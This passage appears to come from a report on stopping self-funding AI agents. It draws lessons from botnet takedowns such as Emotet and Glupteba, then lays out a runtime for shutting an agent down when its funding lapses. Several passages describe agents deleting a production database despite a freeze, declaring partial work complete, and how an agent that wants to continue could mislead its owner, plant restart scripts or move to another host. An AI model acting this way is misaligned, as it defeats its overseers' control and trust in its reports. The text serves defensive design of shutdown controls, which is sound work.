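Hosts and platforms can stop an agent's income as well as its computing. According to samiopenlife, closed publishing accounts and failed job applications left the agent with no regular income within 40 days, although its sponsor still paid for its model calls. A self-funding agent in the same position would have had only its savings to pay for them.

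Model providers can be especially effective at stopping an agent because its copies may all depend on the same company. If ten copies of the shop agent use one account for their model calls, closing that account stops all ten. Providers lose this advantage if the agent runs its own model, but the agent then needs more powerful machines, which raise its costs and give hosts another chance to refuse it.

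Stablecoin issuers can block most x402 payments. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value of these payments was in USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself, but an issuer can freeze the coins inside it. TFTC, a Bitcoin publication, describes an alternative that pays in bitcoin and needs no stablecoin issuer. An issuer therefore has to freeze an agent's stablecoins before the agent exchanges them for bitcoin.

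A freeze affects the agent much as a funding lapse does, except that an outsider chooses when it happens. If the shop agent kept its $3 reserve in the frozen wallet, the freeze would also block the wind-down, so its sponsor should hold the reserve elsewhere.

All these refusals require somebody to identify the agent first. Hodge notes that registering an agent's owner is voluntary and that nobody verifies the claims. The agent's payments may also be too small to trigger checks designed for large transfers. An issuer that sees thousands of five-cent payments can't easily tell whether they come from a self-funding agent, a sponsored one or a script. Freezing the wrong wallet could interrupt a legitimate business.

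Qu and colleagues argue that centralised control can make self-sovereign agents less common but can't prevent them from existing, because an agent can move to another provider or country. This is true if prevention means stopping every attempt. But by their own persistence condition, an agent eventually runs out of copies if outsiders keep shutting them down faster than new ones start. That goal is more achievable because it doesn't require finding every copy at once or closing every route.

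## Emotet, Glupteba and spam payments: lessons from botnet takedowns

Police and companies fighting botnets have long had to shut down copies of a program faster than new ones start, which nobody has yet had to do with a self-sovereign agent. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Attempts to stop botnets have produced court filings, company measurements and academic studies, making botnets the best-documented case of software that keeps running against the wishes of the people whose machines it uses.

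### Emotet: an update from the police

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for attacking bank customers. According to ESET's security blog, WeLiveSecurity (2023), it later became a botnet that installed other criminals' software on infected computers. It spread through email attachments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes an infection that disabled a North Carolina school district's network for two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million.

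Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, explains how the FBI understood the botnet to work. Each infected computer, or bot, had a list of dozens of servers and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes, moving to the next if one had disappeared. Most of the listed servers were hijacked web servers that passed messages to servers the criminals rented.

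In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of this infrastructure, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports. Police then replaced a file on one of the botnet's servers, and bots downloaded the new file as a routine update. The file changed their encryption keys and replaced their list of servers with police servers, which recorded each bot's address but gave it no work.

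The police also set a date for Emotet's removal. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, infected computers received a file that would uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by their own clocks. Once a computer had the file, the removal required no further message.

The weak point was delivery, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get the police update. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. Newman reports that by 19 February, more than three weeks after the operation began, only about 2,000 American computers had received the update and thousands had not. The court's permission to use the update on American computers expired that day, so the FBI had to apply for a two-week extension.

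SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* says the April command removed Emotet from roughly a million computers. The article gives the same figure for the size of the botnet, so the number may not be a count of successful removals. The police file that Newman describes did not remove any other malware on the computer.

### Emotet's return

At about 9:26 p.m. UTC on 14 November 2021, researchers monitoring another botnet, TrickBot, saw it try to download a new program. cyber.wtf (2021) identified the program as Emotet and found that it had been compiled about 35 minutes earlier. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that Emotet's operators were rebuilding their network on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

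TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, report that an operation in October 2020 took down 94% of its core servers, yet the researchers still found more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. Emotet had installed TrickBot on many computers, so each botnet could help to restore the other. Agents that can restart each other pose the same problem. If the lamp shop's agent and its research agent can revive each other, the owner has to stop both before either can act.

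Emotet also still had customers. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who believe that the ransomware group Conti encouraged Emotet's return because it wanted to use the botnet to get into victims' networks again. Emotet's operators could probably afford new servers, too. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that they moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure. That spending works out to about $21,000 a month. The $10.5 million may include money moved more than once, so it isn't a reliable measure of income.

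The new Emotet botnet was much smaller than the old one. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 different bots in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022, or 8% of the 1.6 million that investigators had found before the takedown. The earlier count covered almost ten months and the later one less than four, so the real difference was probably smaller than these counts suggest.

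A change to Microsoft Office seems to have hurt Emotet more permanently than the loss of its servers. Many of its emails carried Word or Excel files whose macros, small programs inside the document, installed the malware. In July 2022, Microsoft finished introducing a default block on macros in documents from the internet. WeLiveSecurity reported a significant drop in infections, after which Emotet's operators tried other kinds of file. They ran three small campaigns in March 2023, and the botnet went quiet in early April.

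WeLiveSecurity says the most likely reason is the lack of an effective replacement for macros, but it also mentions that the operators may have taken a break or sold the botnet. If the first explanation is right, the operators were able to replace their servers within ten months but couldn't find an equally good way to infect computers.

### Glupteba: instructions on the Bitcoin blockchain

Glupteba, which stole passwords and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, had a backup in case it lost its servers. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* and Nozomi Networks' *A Deep Dive into Glupteba Internals* explain how it worked:

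1. If its usual servers don't respond, the bot takes a Bitcoin address stored in its code and uses a public website to look up payments from that address.
2. A Bitcoin payment can include up to 80 bytes of extra data. The bot finds a payment with such data and decrypts it with another stored key.
3. The result is the web address of a new command server, which the bot then contacts.

The operators can therefore move the whole botnet to a new server by making one small payment. Nobody can delete that payment, because no central authority controls the blockchain. Defenders also can't post a false address, since only someone with the private key can make a payment from the operators' account.

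The websites that bots use to read the blockchain are a possible weakness. They could block lookups of known Glupteba addresses, but there are many such sites, and the botnet's operators could add new ones to the program.

In December 2021, Google and several internet companies took Glupteba's servers offline. Google had also removed about 63 million Google Docs files that distributed the malware, along with more than 1,000 accounts. It sued two Russian men whom it accused of running the botnet, and warned that the operators would probably try to recover through the blockchain.

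In the court's opinion in *Google LLC v. Starovikov*, Judge Cote (2022) records Google's claim that the Glupteba defendants set up new servers after it had taken the old ones down. According to SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google's Disruption Efforts*, researchers at the security company Nozomi Networks found that the operators took six months to build a new campaign, which began in June 2022. The Hacker News (2022) reports that this campaign used 17 Bitcoin addresses, up from four in 2021, and ten times as many command servers hidden behind the anonymity network Tor.

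However, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports 78% fewer infected computers after a year. The two findings are compatible because the number of Bitcoin addresses and hidden servers measures how carefully the operators protected the botnet, whereas Google counted the computers they still controlled. Google had an interest in showing that its operation had worked, but it also admitted that the operators were active again on other companies' platforms.

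In September 2022, the defendants' lawyer said they could provide the private keys to the botnet's Bitcoin addresses if Google paid each of them $1 million, plus $110,000 in legal fees, and didn't report them to the police. They said the keys would help Google shut the botnet down. Google refused, called the offer extortionate and reported it to law enforcement. Cote ruled against the defendants in November.

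In a later, undated analysis, Nozomi Networks describes Glupteba as inactive but able to restart at any moment. Its operators would only need to post a new address for the surviving bots to find.

### Tracing the money with test purchases

Other researchers looked for something criminals couldn't replace so easily. In 2010, much of the world's spam advertised medicines, fake luxury watches and pirated software. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion spam links over three months, grouped the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders.

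One order shows how many services a sale needed. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The shop's web address came from a Russian company, its website was hosted in Brazil, and its payment page was hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Each card payment showed which bank had accepted it for the shop. In the 76 purchases with this information, the researchers found only 13 banks. They estimated each bank's share of the spam and concluded that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised.

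Having few suppliers doesn't by itself create a bottleneck. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but a spammer could buy new ones elsewhere. The researchers therefore also considered what each replacement would cost. The table combines their figures with later ones from *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012).

| What the shop loses | Cost of a replacement | Time needed |
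|---|---|---|
| Web address | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| 1,000 hijacked computers | $5–10 in Asia, about $200 in Western countries | Available on demand |
| Server at a host that ignores complaints | From $30 a month | Available on demand |
| Account with a bank that accepts card payments | Setup fees, and possibly the money the old bank has held back | From five days to several weeks |

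When a shop loses its bank account, the largest cost can be the money the bank has held back. Banks that accept risky shops commonly hold 10% of each shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If a shop sells $10,000 of pills a day, its bank holds between $90,000 and $180,000, which the shop may lose if the bank closes its account for illegal sales. Five days without card payments would cost another $50,000 in sales. Losing a web address for ten minutes would cost about $70 in sales, plus a dollar for the new address.

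Levchenko and colleagues proposed that customers' card issuers refuse certain payments to banks known to serve spammers. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes their argument that a few test purchases could update a blacklist of these banks faster than spammers could find new banks.

### When the card networks acted

The card networks instead put pressure on the shops' banks. In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and increased its fines. A brand owner could make a test purchase from a shop selling fakes and send the evidence to Visa or MasterCard. The network then identified the shop's bank and told it to deal with the problem or face a fine. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to offer card payments to shops.

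McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programs and their banks for two years. The clearest success was against pirated software, where persistent complaints stopped most credit card sales. Action against pharmacies was less thorough and had weaker effects. Some programs closed, while others switched to riskier payment methods and converted fewer visitors into buyers.

The method worked only if investigators could buy something. In a talk, McCoy (2016) described how rogue payment companies had learned to block suspected test purchases while letting ordinary orders through. They used anti-fraud software and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Without a successful purchase, a brand owner couldn't find out which bank to complain about.

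Payment services were also scarce only because these shops sold to the general public, and most of their customers wanted to pay by card. McCoy and colleagues note that cards brought in over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue. Emotet's customers were other criminals, so a complaint to Visa would have made little difference to its operators.

Police can still seize cryptocurrency if they find where it is held, but taking criminals' savings doesn't stop them from earning more. In a later operation against the Qakbot botnet, authorities removed the malware from victims' machines and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The botnet had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, which also reports the seizure.

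A self-funding agent might rely on card payments or cryptocurrency, depending on its customers. If the lamp shop's agent sold product descriptions to ordinary businesses, many would want to pay by card, and the agent would need a payment company willing to serve it. If it sold only to other agents that paid in stablecoins, closing its card account would not cut off its income. Anyone trying to stop such an agent should therefore estimate, for each service it uses, how long the agent would need to find a replacement and whether its savings would last until then.

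### Four botnets in one operation

Authorities still rely heavily on taking down servers. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (Tsvetkova, 2026) reports that criminals used them to overwhelm websites with traffic, including some US Department of Defense sites. Most of the infected devices were household and office equipment such as webcams and digital video recorders.

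Acting against several botnets at once makes it harder for one to rebuild another, as TrickBot did for Emotet. But taking down a botnet's servers doesn't secure the devices it infected. If a webcam's owner never updates it or changes a weak password, another criminal can infect it the same way.

Takedowns can be useful even if the botnet eventually recovers. Emotet returned after ten months and Glupteba after six, but both were smaller, and the criminals had to spend time and money rebuilding them. A takedown can also protect many victims. However, disabling a server that the operators can replace is not a reliable way to keep a program stopped.

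### A botnet that needed renewal

Emotet's bots contacted a server every 15 minutes, so they already had the connection a lease requires. They used it to request work and updates, and when no server responded, they kept trying. If the program had instead deleted itself after 24 hours without a newly signed permission from its operators, every running bot would have stopped within a day of police seizing the servers and the signing key. The police wouldn't have needed to deliver an update, and a computer that was off at the time would have removed the program soon after it was next switched on.

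Emotet's operators had no reason to make the malware shut down when it lost contact with their servers, because any long server fault would then have destroyed their botnet. The police had to add an end date afterwards, and it worked only on the computers they could reach. An agent's sponsor can set an end date before the agent starts.

Even a blockchain message could carry such a permission. Old messages would remain on the blockchain forever, but each would contain an expiry date, so they couldn't keep the agent running. Someone who wanted a program to survive would leave out the renewal requirement, as botnet operators do, and outsiders would again have to look for services they could deny it.

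### Stolen machines and expensive models

Unlike an agent whose operator pays to run it, a bot runs on a hijacked computer, and the victim pays for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. Emotet's operators had to pay for their rented servers, but missing a payment would not have removed the program from victims' computers, because keeping it there cost the operators nothing.

A large language model needs much more expensive hardware than botnet malware does. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 100 gigabytes of memory just to load. Neither a webcam nor an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold it. An agent could try to spread the model over several hijacked computers, but they would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every token, which would make it very slow. We can therefore learn little from botnets about how easily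 a large model could survive on stolen machines. They are a better guide to small models, which can already run on a single laptop.

An agent could also keep only its runtime on hijacked computers, since the runtime needs little computing power, and call a model elsewhere. It would then have to pay for the calls or steal them, as the thieves who used the small agency's AWS keys did. But a theft on that scale is conspicuous, and the provider can cancel a stolen key as soon as somebody notices.

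The botnets also had human operators, who negotiated with other criminals, rewrote the software and found new ways to infect computers after each takedown. A self-sovereign agent would have to do this work itself, so the botnets' recoveries are weak evidence that an agent could do it alone. The recoveries are more relevant to an agent whose developer wants it to survive, because that developer could rebuild it as Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet.

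## What the cases share, and a runtime built from them

Emotet's operators designed the program to survive the loss of its servers. A sponsor who wants an agent to end gracefully when its funding lapses can build in the shutdown before the agent starts, using parts of all eight cases.

| Case | What it measures | Who enforces the limit | How fast it acts | State and obligations | Who can refill | Revival |
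|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing | Cost, sometimes estimated | The host | Up to two days late | Data usually stays for a while; open business goes unrecorded | Account holder or a stored card | On payment, or automatically next month |
| Metered operating systems and runtimes | Processor time or tokens | The kernel or runtime | At once, or before the next call | State stays intact; some runtimes flag uncertain payments | Whoever controls the meter | By refilling the meter |
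| Leases | Time since renewal | The service that checks the lease | Within one term | Another holder may take over the work | The grantor | Only with a new lease |
| Expiring credentials | Time since issue | Each service that accepts the token | Usually about an hour | The program keeps running without access | The issuer, often automatically | Easy if a refresh token survives |
| Chip licences | Clock cycles or operations | The chip | When the allowance ends, often days later | The chip halts mid-calculation | Regulator or manufacturer | With a new licence |
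| Conway Automaton | Credit balance | Conway Cloud, and code the agent can edit | At zero | The last money goes on finding income | Agent, creator or any payer | By payment, if the wallet key survives |
| Self-funding agents | Income against costs | Nobody, unless outsiders refuse service | When savings run out | Depends on the agent | Agent and its customers | From any surviving copy |
| Botnet takedowns | Nothing | Police and companies | Three months from seizure to removal for Emotet | Machines often stay infected | The operators | Emotet returned after ten months |

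Programs stopped reliably when someone else controlled something they needed and couldn't replace. Azure can take back a machine, and a payment service can reject an expired token. Emotet came back because it could replace its servers. None of the eight cases would have determined by itself what happened to the lamp shop's $60 refund. Agent libOS comes closest, because it marks the payment as unknown and doesn't send it again.

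The cases differ most in who enforces the limit. An Automaton agent can edit much of the code that is supposed to stop it. In KeyKOS, using the time on a meter and refilling the meter are separate rights. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) explains that the key to a meter lets a program use the time on it but not change the amount.

The cases also differ in what happens to the last of the money. Cloud customers often spend past their limit, and Automaton's agents spend their last ten cents looking for more money. Only a few research runtimes reserve money for an orderly shutdown.

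Very few of these systems make stopping final. KeyKOS was built for continuity. Bomberger and colleagues report that at a trade show in 1990 its developers pulled the plug on request, and every window was back on the screen within 30 seconds of the power returning. Such recovery is excellent for a commercial computer but dangerous for an agent that should stay stopped. Some Microsoft subscriptions sold through partners come closer to a final ending, because nobody can reactivate them after they expire. They spend 30 days expired and then 90 days disabled, with the data open only to administrators. The shop's agent should likewise leave readable records and be impossible to reactivate.

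### Six states for the shop agent

Suppose the owner authorises $50 and an end date a month away. The runtime sets aside $8 as the wind-down reserve, which leaves $42 for ordinary work. At $4.42 a day, that lasts about nine and a half days.

| State | What triggers it | Tools the agent keeps | Who enforces it | What the sponsor is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The owner approves a budget and an end date | Everything its job needs | The runtime, before each call | Spending so far and the end date |
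| Notice | About $13 of ordinary money left, or three days to the end date | Current jobs and orders it can finish in time; no new helpers, machines or subscriptions | The runtime | Money left, expected end and how to renew |
| Wind-down | Ordinary money gone or end date reached | Checking refunds, writing to affected customers, writing the handover | The runtime and the program that holds the keys | The wind-down has begun, with a list of open orders |
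| Stopped | Handover finished, 20 minutes over or wind-down money spent | None | The host | The handover, the unspent money and anything uncertain |
| Archived | Machine off and keys revoked | None | The storage service | Where the records are and when they will go |
| Deleted | 30 days in the archive | None | The storage service | Confirmation of deletion |

The notice is sent when $13 remains, enough for three days' ordinary spending. If the agent began spending $4 an hour, the most its permissions allow, the money would last little more than three hours. The owner might not see the notice in time, so nothing later in the sequence should depend on her having read it. Before a two-week holiday, she would need to authorise about $70.

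The runtime has to start the wind-down, because agents judge their own budgets poorly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn their abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent ran out of tokens before stopping on its own, and some agents did substantially better when the researchers let them exceed the budget. Another agent submitted a partial file with 49 answers and declared the job complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

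Sub-agents should finish before their parent agent so that it can include their results. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a runtime in which every time budget has a soft deadline and a later hard one. As the soft deadline approaches, the runtime prompts the active agent to pull its findings together, and it applies the same rule to sub-agents. Completed sub-agent reports survive even if the run ends abnormally.

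When the agent may no longer take orders, the shop's runtime should remove the ordering and purchasing tools and replace the agent's lease with a narrower one, using a new fencing token to block late requests. Telling the agent about the restriction isn't enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent acknowledged a freeze on changes and then deleted a production database, because nothing between the agent and the database enforced the freeze.

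The runtime also has to check the handover. A list with no open refunds could mean that the agent settled them all or that it wrote nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested automatic checks on documents that kept their structure but lost their content, such as a contract with all its headings but no clauses. The checks accepted 14 of 60. The runtime should therefore compare the handover with its own record of payments, order by order, and add whatever is missing.

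### The order in which permissions end

Suppose the ordinary money runs out at 14:00.

1. New work ends at 14:00. The agent can still ask the payment company about order 311, but it can't create an order 312.
2. The wind-down tools go at 14:20, or earlier if the agent submits its handover.
3. The credentials follow immediately. If they expired first, the agent couldn't check the refund. If they outlasted the machine, a copy elsewhere could still use them.
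4. The host shuts down the machine a few minutes later. If the shutdown fails, the program left running has no keys.
5. The stored state goes last, 30 days later, because the owner needs it to settle what the agent couldn't.

Only the runtime's own credential for switching off machines outlasts the agent's.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the reason for revoking an agent's credentials before shutting down its machine. In its design for agents on Kubernetes, every action passes through a gateway, and separate tool servers hold the secrets. Once an operator revokes the agent's identity, the agent can't act even if its program is still running. This conclusion rests on the architecture and worked examples of attacks rather than measurements, so a builder still has to check for paths that bypass the gateway.

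### An $8 reserve

The reserve has to cover costs that the meter hasn't yet recorded, the wind-down itself and storage for the archive. Let *r* be the agent's fastest spending rate, *L* the metering lag, *w* the length of the wind-down, *s* the daily price of storage and *d* the number of days:

reserve before margin = *r*(*L* + *w*) + *sd*

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot from 15 minutes of metering lag | $4 × 0.25 hours | $1.00 |
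| Wind-down of 20 minutes | $4 × 1/3 hour | $1.33 |
| Storage for 30 days | $0.10 × 30 | $3.00 |
| Total | | $5.33 |
| Total with a margin of half | $5.33 × 1.5 | $8.00 |

A reserve of $3 would have paid only for the storage. Raising it to $8 means the shop gets about one day less of ordinary work from each $50. The runtime should pay for the storage before it stops the agent, because the storage company may delete the handover if it isn't paid. Any remaining money goes back to the owner, and the agent can't use it to extend the 20 minutes.

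The lag matters most. If the runtime relied on a cloud bill that arrived six hours late, the first line would be $24 and the reserve $42.50, leaving only $7.50 for work. A runtime can avoid most of the lag by counting model calls itself.

A smaller problem is that reserving money before each call can block a call the agent could afford. The default estimator in *Token Budgets* reserved on average 6.2 times a call's actual cost. At that rate, a three-cent call would need about 19 cents available, so an agent with 18 cents left could be unable to make its last call. A more accurate estimator reserved only about 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost but added one to two seconds per call, which hardly matters in a 20-minute wind-down. With reasoning models, the limit on answer length may not cover hidden reasoning, which providers also bill for. The runtime should limit hidden reasoning separately or use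 a model without it.

### Refills, income and revival

The sponsor should hold the right to add money. Giving that right to more people makes a false ending less likely, because someone else can pay when the sponsor's card expires, but each of them can also keep an unwanted agent running. A reasonable compromise is one named deputy who can add a single week's money while the owner is away. The agent's record should name both people. University of Pennsylvania's *Telescript agents* shows that Telescript agents already carried separate entries for an owner and a sponsor. The agent itself gets only the right to spend the money it has, as in KeyKOS.

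Whether the agent may ask for money is harder to decide. Foster lists negotiating for more resources as one way an agent could degrade gracefully, and the agent may have information the owner lacks, such as that a large order is two days from delivery. However, an agent that may ask can also exaggerate, pester or appeal to customers. The shop's agent should be able to make one request during the notice, to the owner only, stating the amount and the work it would pay for. The runtime would send the request with its own figures. The agent should make no requests during the wind-down, because the owner has already had her chance to decide and the agent has other things to do.

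Income should never move an agent's end date, even though it seems odd to stop an agent that brings in $200 a day because its owner missed a $50 payment. Customers' payments don't show that the owner still wants the agent, and experiments on agents under scarcity give reasons not to make survival depend on the next sale. Sales should therefore go into an account that the agent can't spend from. If the owner wants a busy week to pay for more model calls, she can let income raise the budget up to a fixed maximum.

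A payment during the notice can continue the run, but once the wind-down has begun, the agent should finish it and the owner must approve a new run. This will annoy an owner who pays two minutes late, but the agent may already have told customers that it is closing, and reversing halfway would leave some of them with the wrong information. The wind-down takes at most 20 minutes, and the new run can start from the handover.

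Paying an old bill should only settle the debt. The approval for a new run should specify the saved state, the budget and the end date, and it should expire if nobody uses it within a day. Podala Narasimha similarly ties each human approval to one exact action, so that nobody can reuse it for another. Archived approvals should have no force either. Zhang applies this rule throughout Agent libOS, where records can explain an earlier decision but never grant permission.

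Stopping some agents is itself dangerous. If an agent controlled the heating in a greenhouse, a hard stop on a January night could kill the plants. A longer reserve would protect them, but it would also give a faulty agent longer to control the heating. It is better to separate the agent from the function it performs, so that the agent stops on time and an ordinary thermostat with fixed settings takes over. The thermostat may waste fuel, but it needs no model and no budget for tokens. Where only a person can take over, the notice period has to be long enough to find one. If neither a person nor a simpler device can do the job, the sponsor should secure the money in advance and not use a funding lapse to stop the agent.

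### Four agents

The design holds up differently against different agents.

| Part of the design | Agent that crashes | Agent that loops | Agent that wants to continue but has no outside resources | Agent with its own money and another host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Holds | Holds if all helpers share it | Holds | Covers only the sponsor's money |
| Wind-down | Runtime writes the handover | Runtime may have to write the handover | Agent may mislead the owner | May give the agent time to move |
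| End of credentials | Holds | Holds | Holds | Covers only keys the sponsor controls |
| Machine shutdown | Holds | Holds | Holds unless the isolation fails | Stops one copy |
| Staying stopped | Holds if restarts check funding | Holds | Holds unless someone revives it | Fails |

If the agent crashes after sending the refund, the runtime can use the record it saved beforehand to query the payment company, or it can list the refund as unconfirmed. Neither requires a model. A crash of the runtime is more serious, because then nothing is tracking the money. The host should therefore rent out the machine on an hourly lease that only the runtime can renew, so that a crash costs the shop about an hour's rent. The remaining danger is an automatic restart, so a restarted runtime has to read the funding record before it wakes the agent.

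A looping agent eventually reaches the spending limit, but the runtime can stop it sooner. Bhardwaj and colleagues end a run after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing. If that number is three, an agent that makes progress twice and then gets stuck stops after its fifth attempt, even if it is allowed ten. Their first version of this rule failed because it compared the files with a copy made at the start, so after one change every later attempt looked productive. The rule has to compare each attempt with the previous one. An agent can also change something on every attempt without helping, such as by restarting a program when the real problem is a broken database. Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker covers that case by handing the problem to a person when repeated repairs fail.

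Loops between agents need a shared limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if the shop's agent and its research agent each have their own allowance for sending work back, the two can keep restarting each other forever, because each restart restores the other's allowance. For parallel helpers, a lock on the shared balance is enough, with no need for a special programming language. In *Token Budgets*, a carelessly written counter overspent in all 30 trials, while an ordinary Python counter with a lock never did.

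An agent that wants to continue has more ways to cause trouble, but without outside resources, all of them involve breaking its isolation or influencing people. The limits on money, keys and machines are meant to hold even if, as Podala Narasimha assumes, an attacker controls every tool choice the agent makes. The handover is less secure. The agent could leave a refund open to seem needed, urge customers to complain about the closure, or save a script that restarts it when the owner opens the archive. The runtime can send customers a fixed message and take the list of open orders from its own records. The owner should treat archived files as documents, never run them, and start any new agent from a clean installation. She could still revive the old agent because she found its last report persuasive.

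If an agent has its own wallet and a second host, the lapse stops the copy on the shop's machine and cancels the keys the shop controls, but the other copy keeps running. A wind-down could make matters worse by giving the agent 20 minutes to move customer data, so an owner who suspects a second copy should use the kill switch instead. Her records may still help a host or model provider identify which account to close.

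The useful precautions are in place from the first day. The shop's agent doesn't need a wallet or permission to rent machines, and its network access can be limited to a short list of addresses. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent can reach only the gateway, one model service and the system that looks up addresses. An agent under these restrictions would have to break out before it could acquire a second host.

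### Lapse drills

A builder should rehearse the wind-down every quarter and after any change to the runtime. The drills should use test accounts so that no real customer receives a refund.

1. Let the funding lapse on purpose. Give a test agent $10, of which $8 is the reserve, and three orders, one with an unconfirmed refund. Ignore every notice. The handover should list the refund, the keys should stop working, and the providers' final bills should total no more than $10.
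2. Kill the agent just after it sends a payment, then repeat the test by killing the runtime. No second payment should go out, and the machine should shut down within the hour.
3. Disconnect the billing service for ten minutes. A funded agent should pause and resume without telling customers that it is closing.
4. After a completed stop, reboot every machine, pay an old invoice and wait for the first of the next month. Nothing should start.
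5. Restore a three-week-old backup on another machine and let it try to send the refund. The payment program should reject its lease number.
6. Replace the handover with a page of headings. The runtime should notice that the open orders are missing and add them.
7. Remove the code that enforces the time limit and run the tests. One of them should fail. When Bhardwaj and colleagues did this, a run with a two-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds, and their test caught it.
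8. Ask the deputy to use the kill switch while the owner is away, with only the written instructions. Podala Narasimha recommends making it a single action that staff have rehearsed. Time it from the phone call to the last accepted request, and multiply by $4 an hour to see what the delay would cost.
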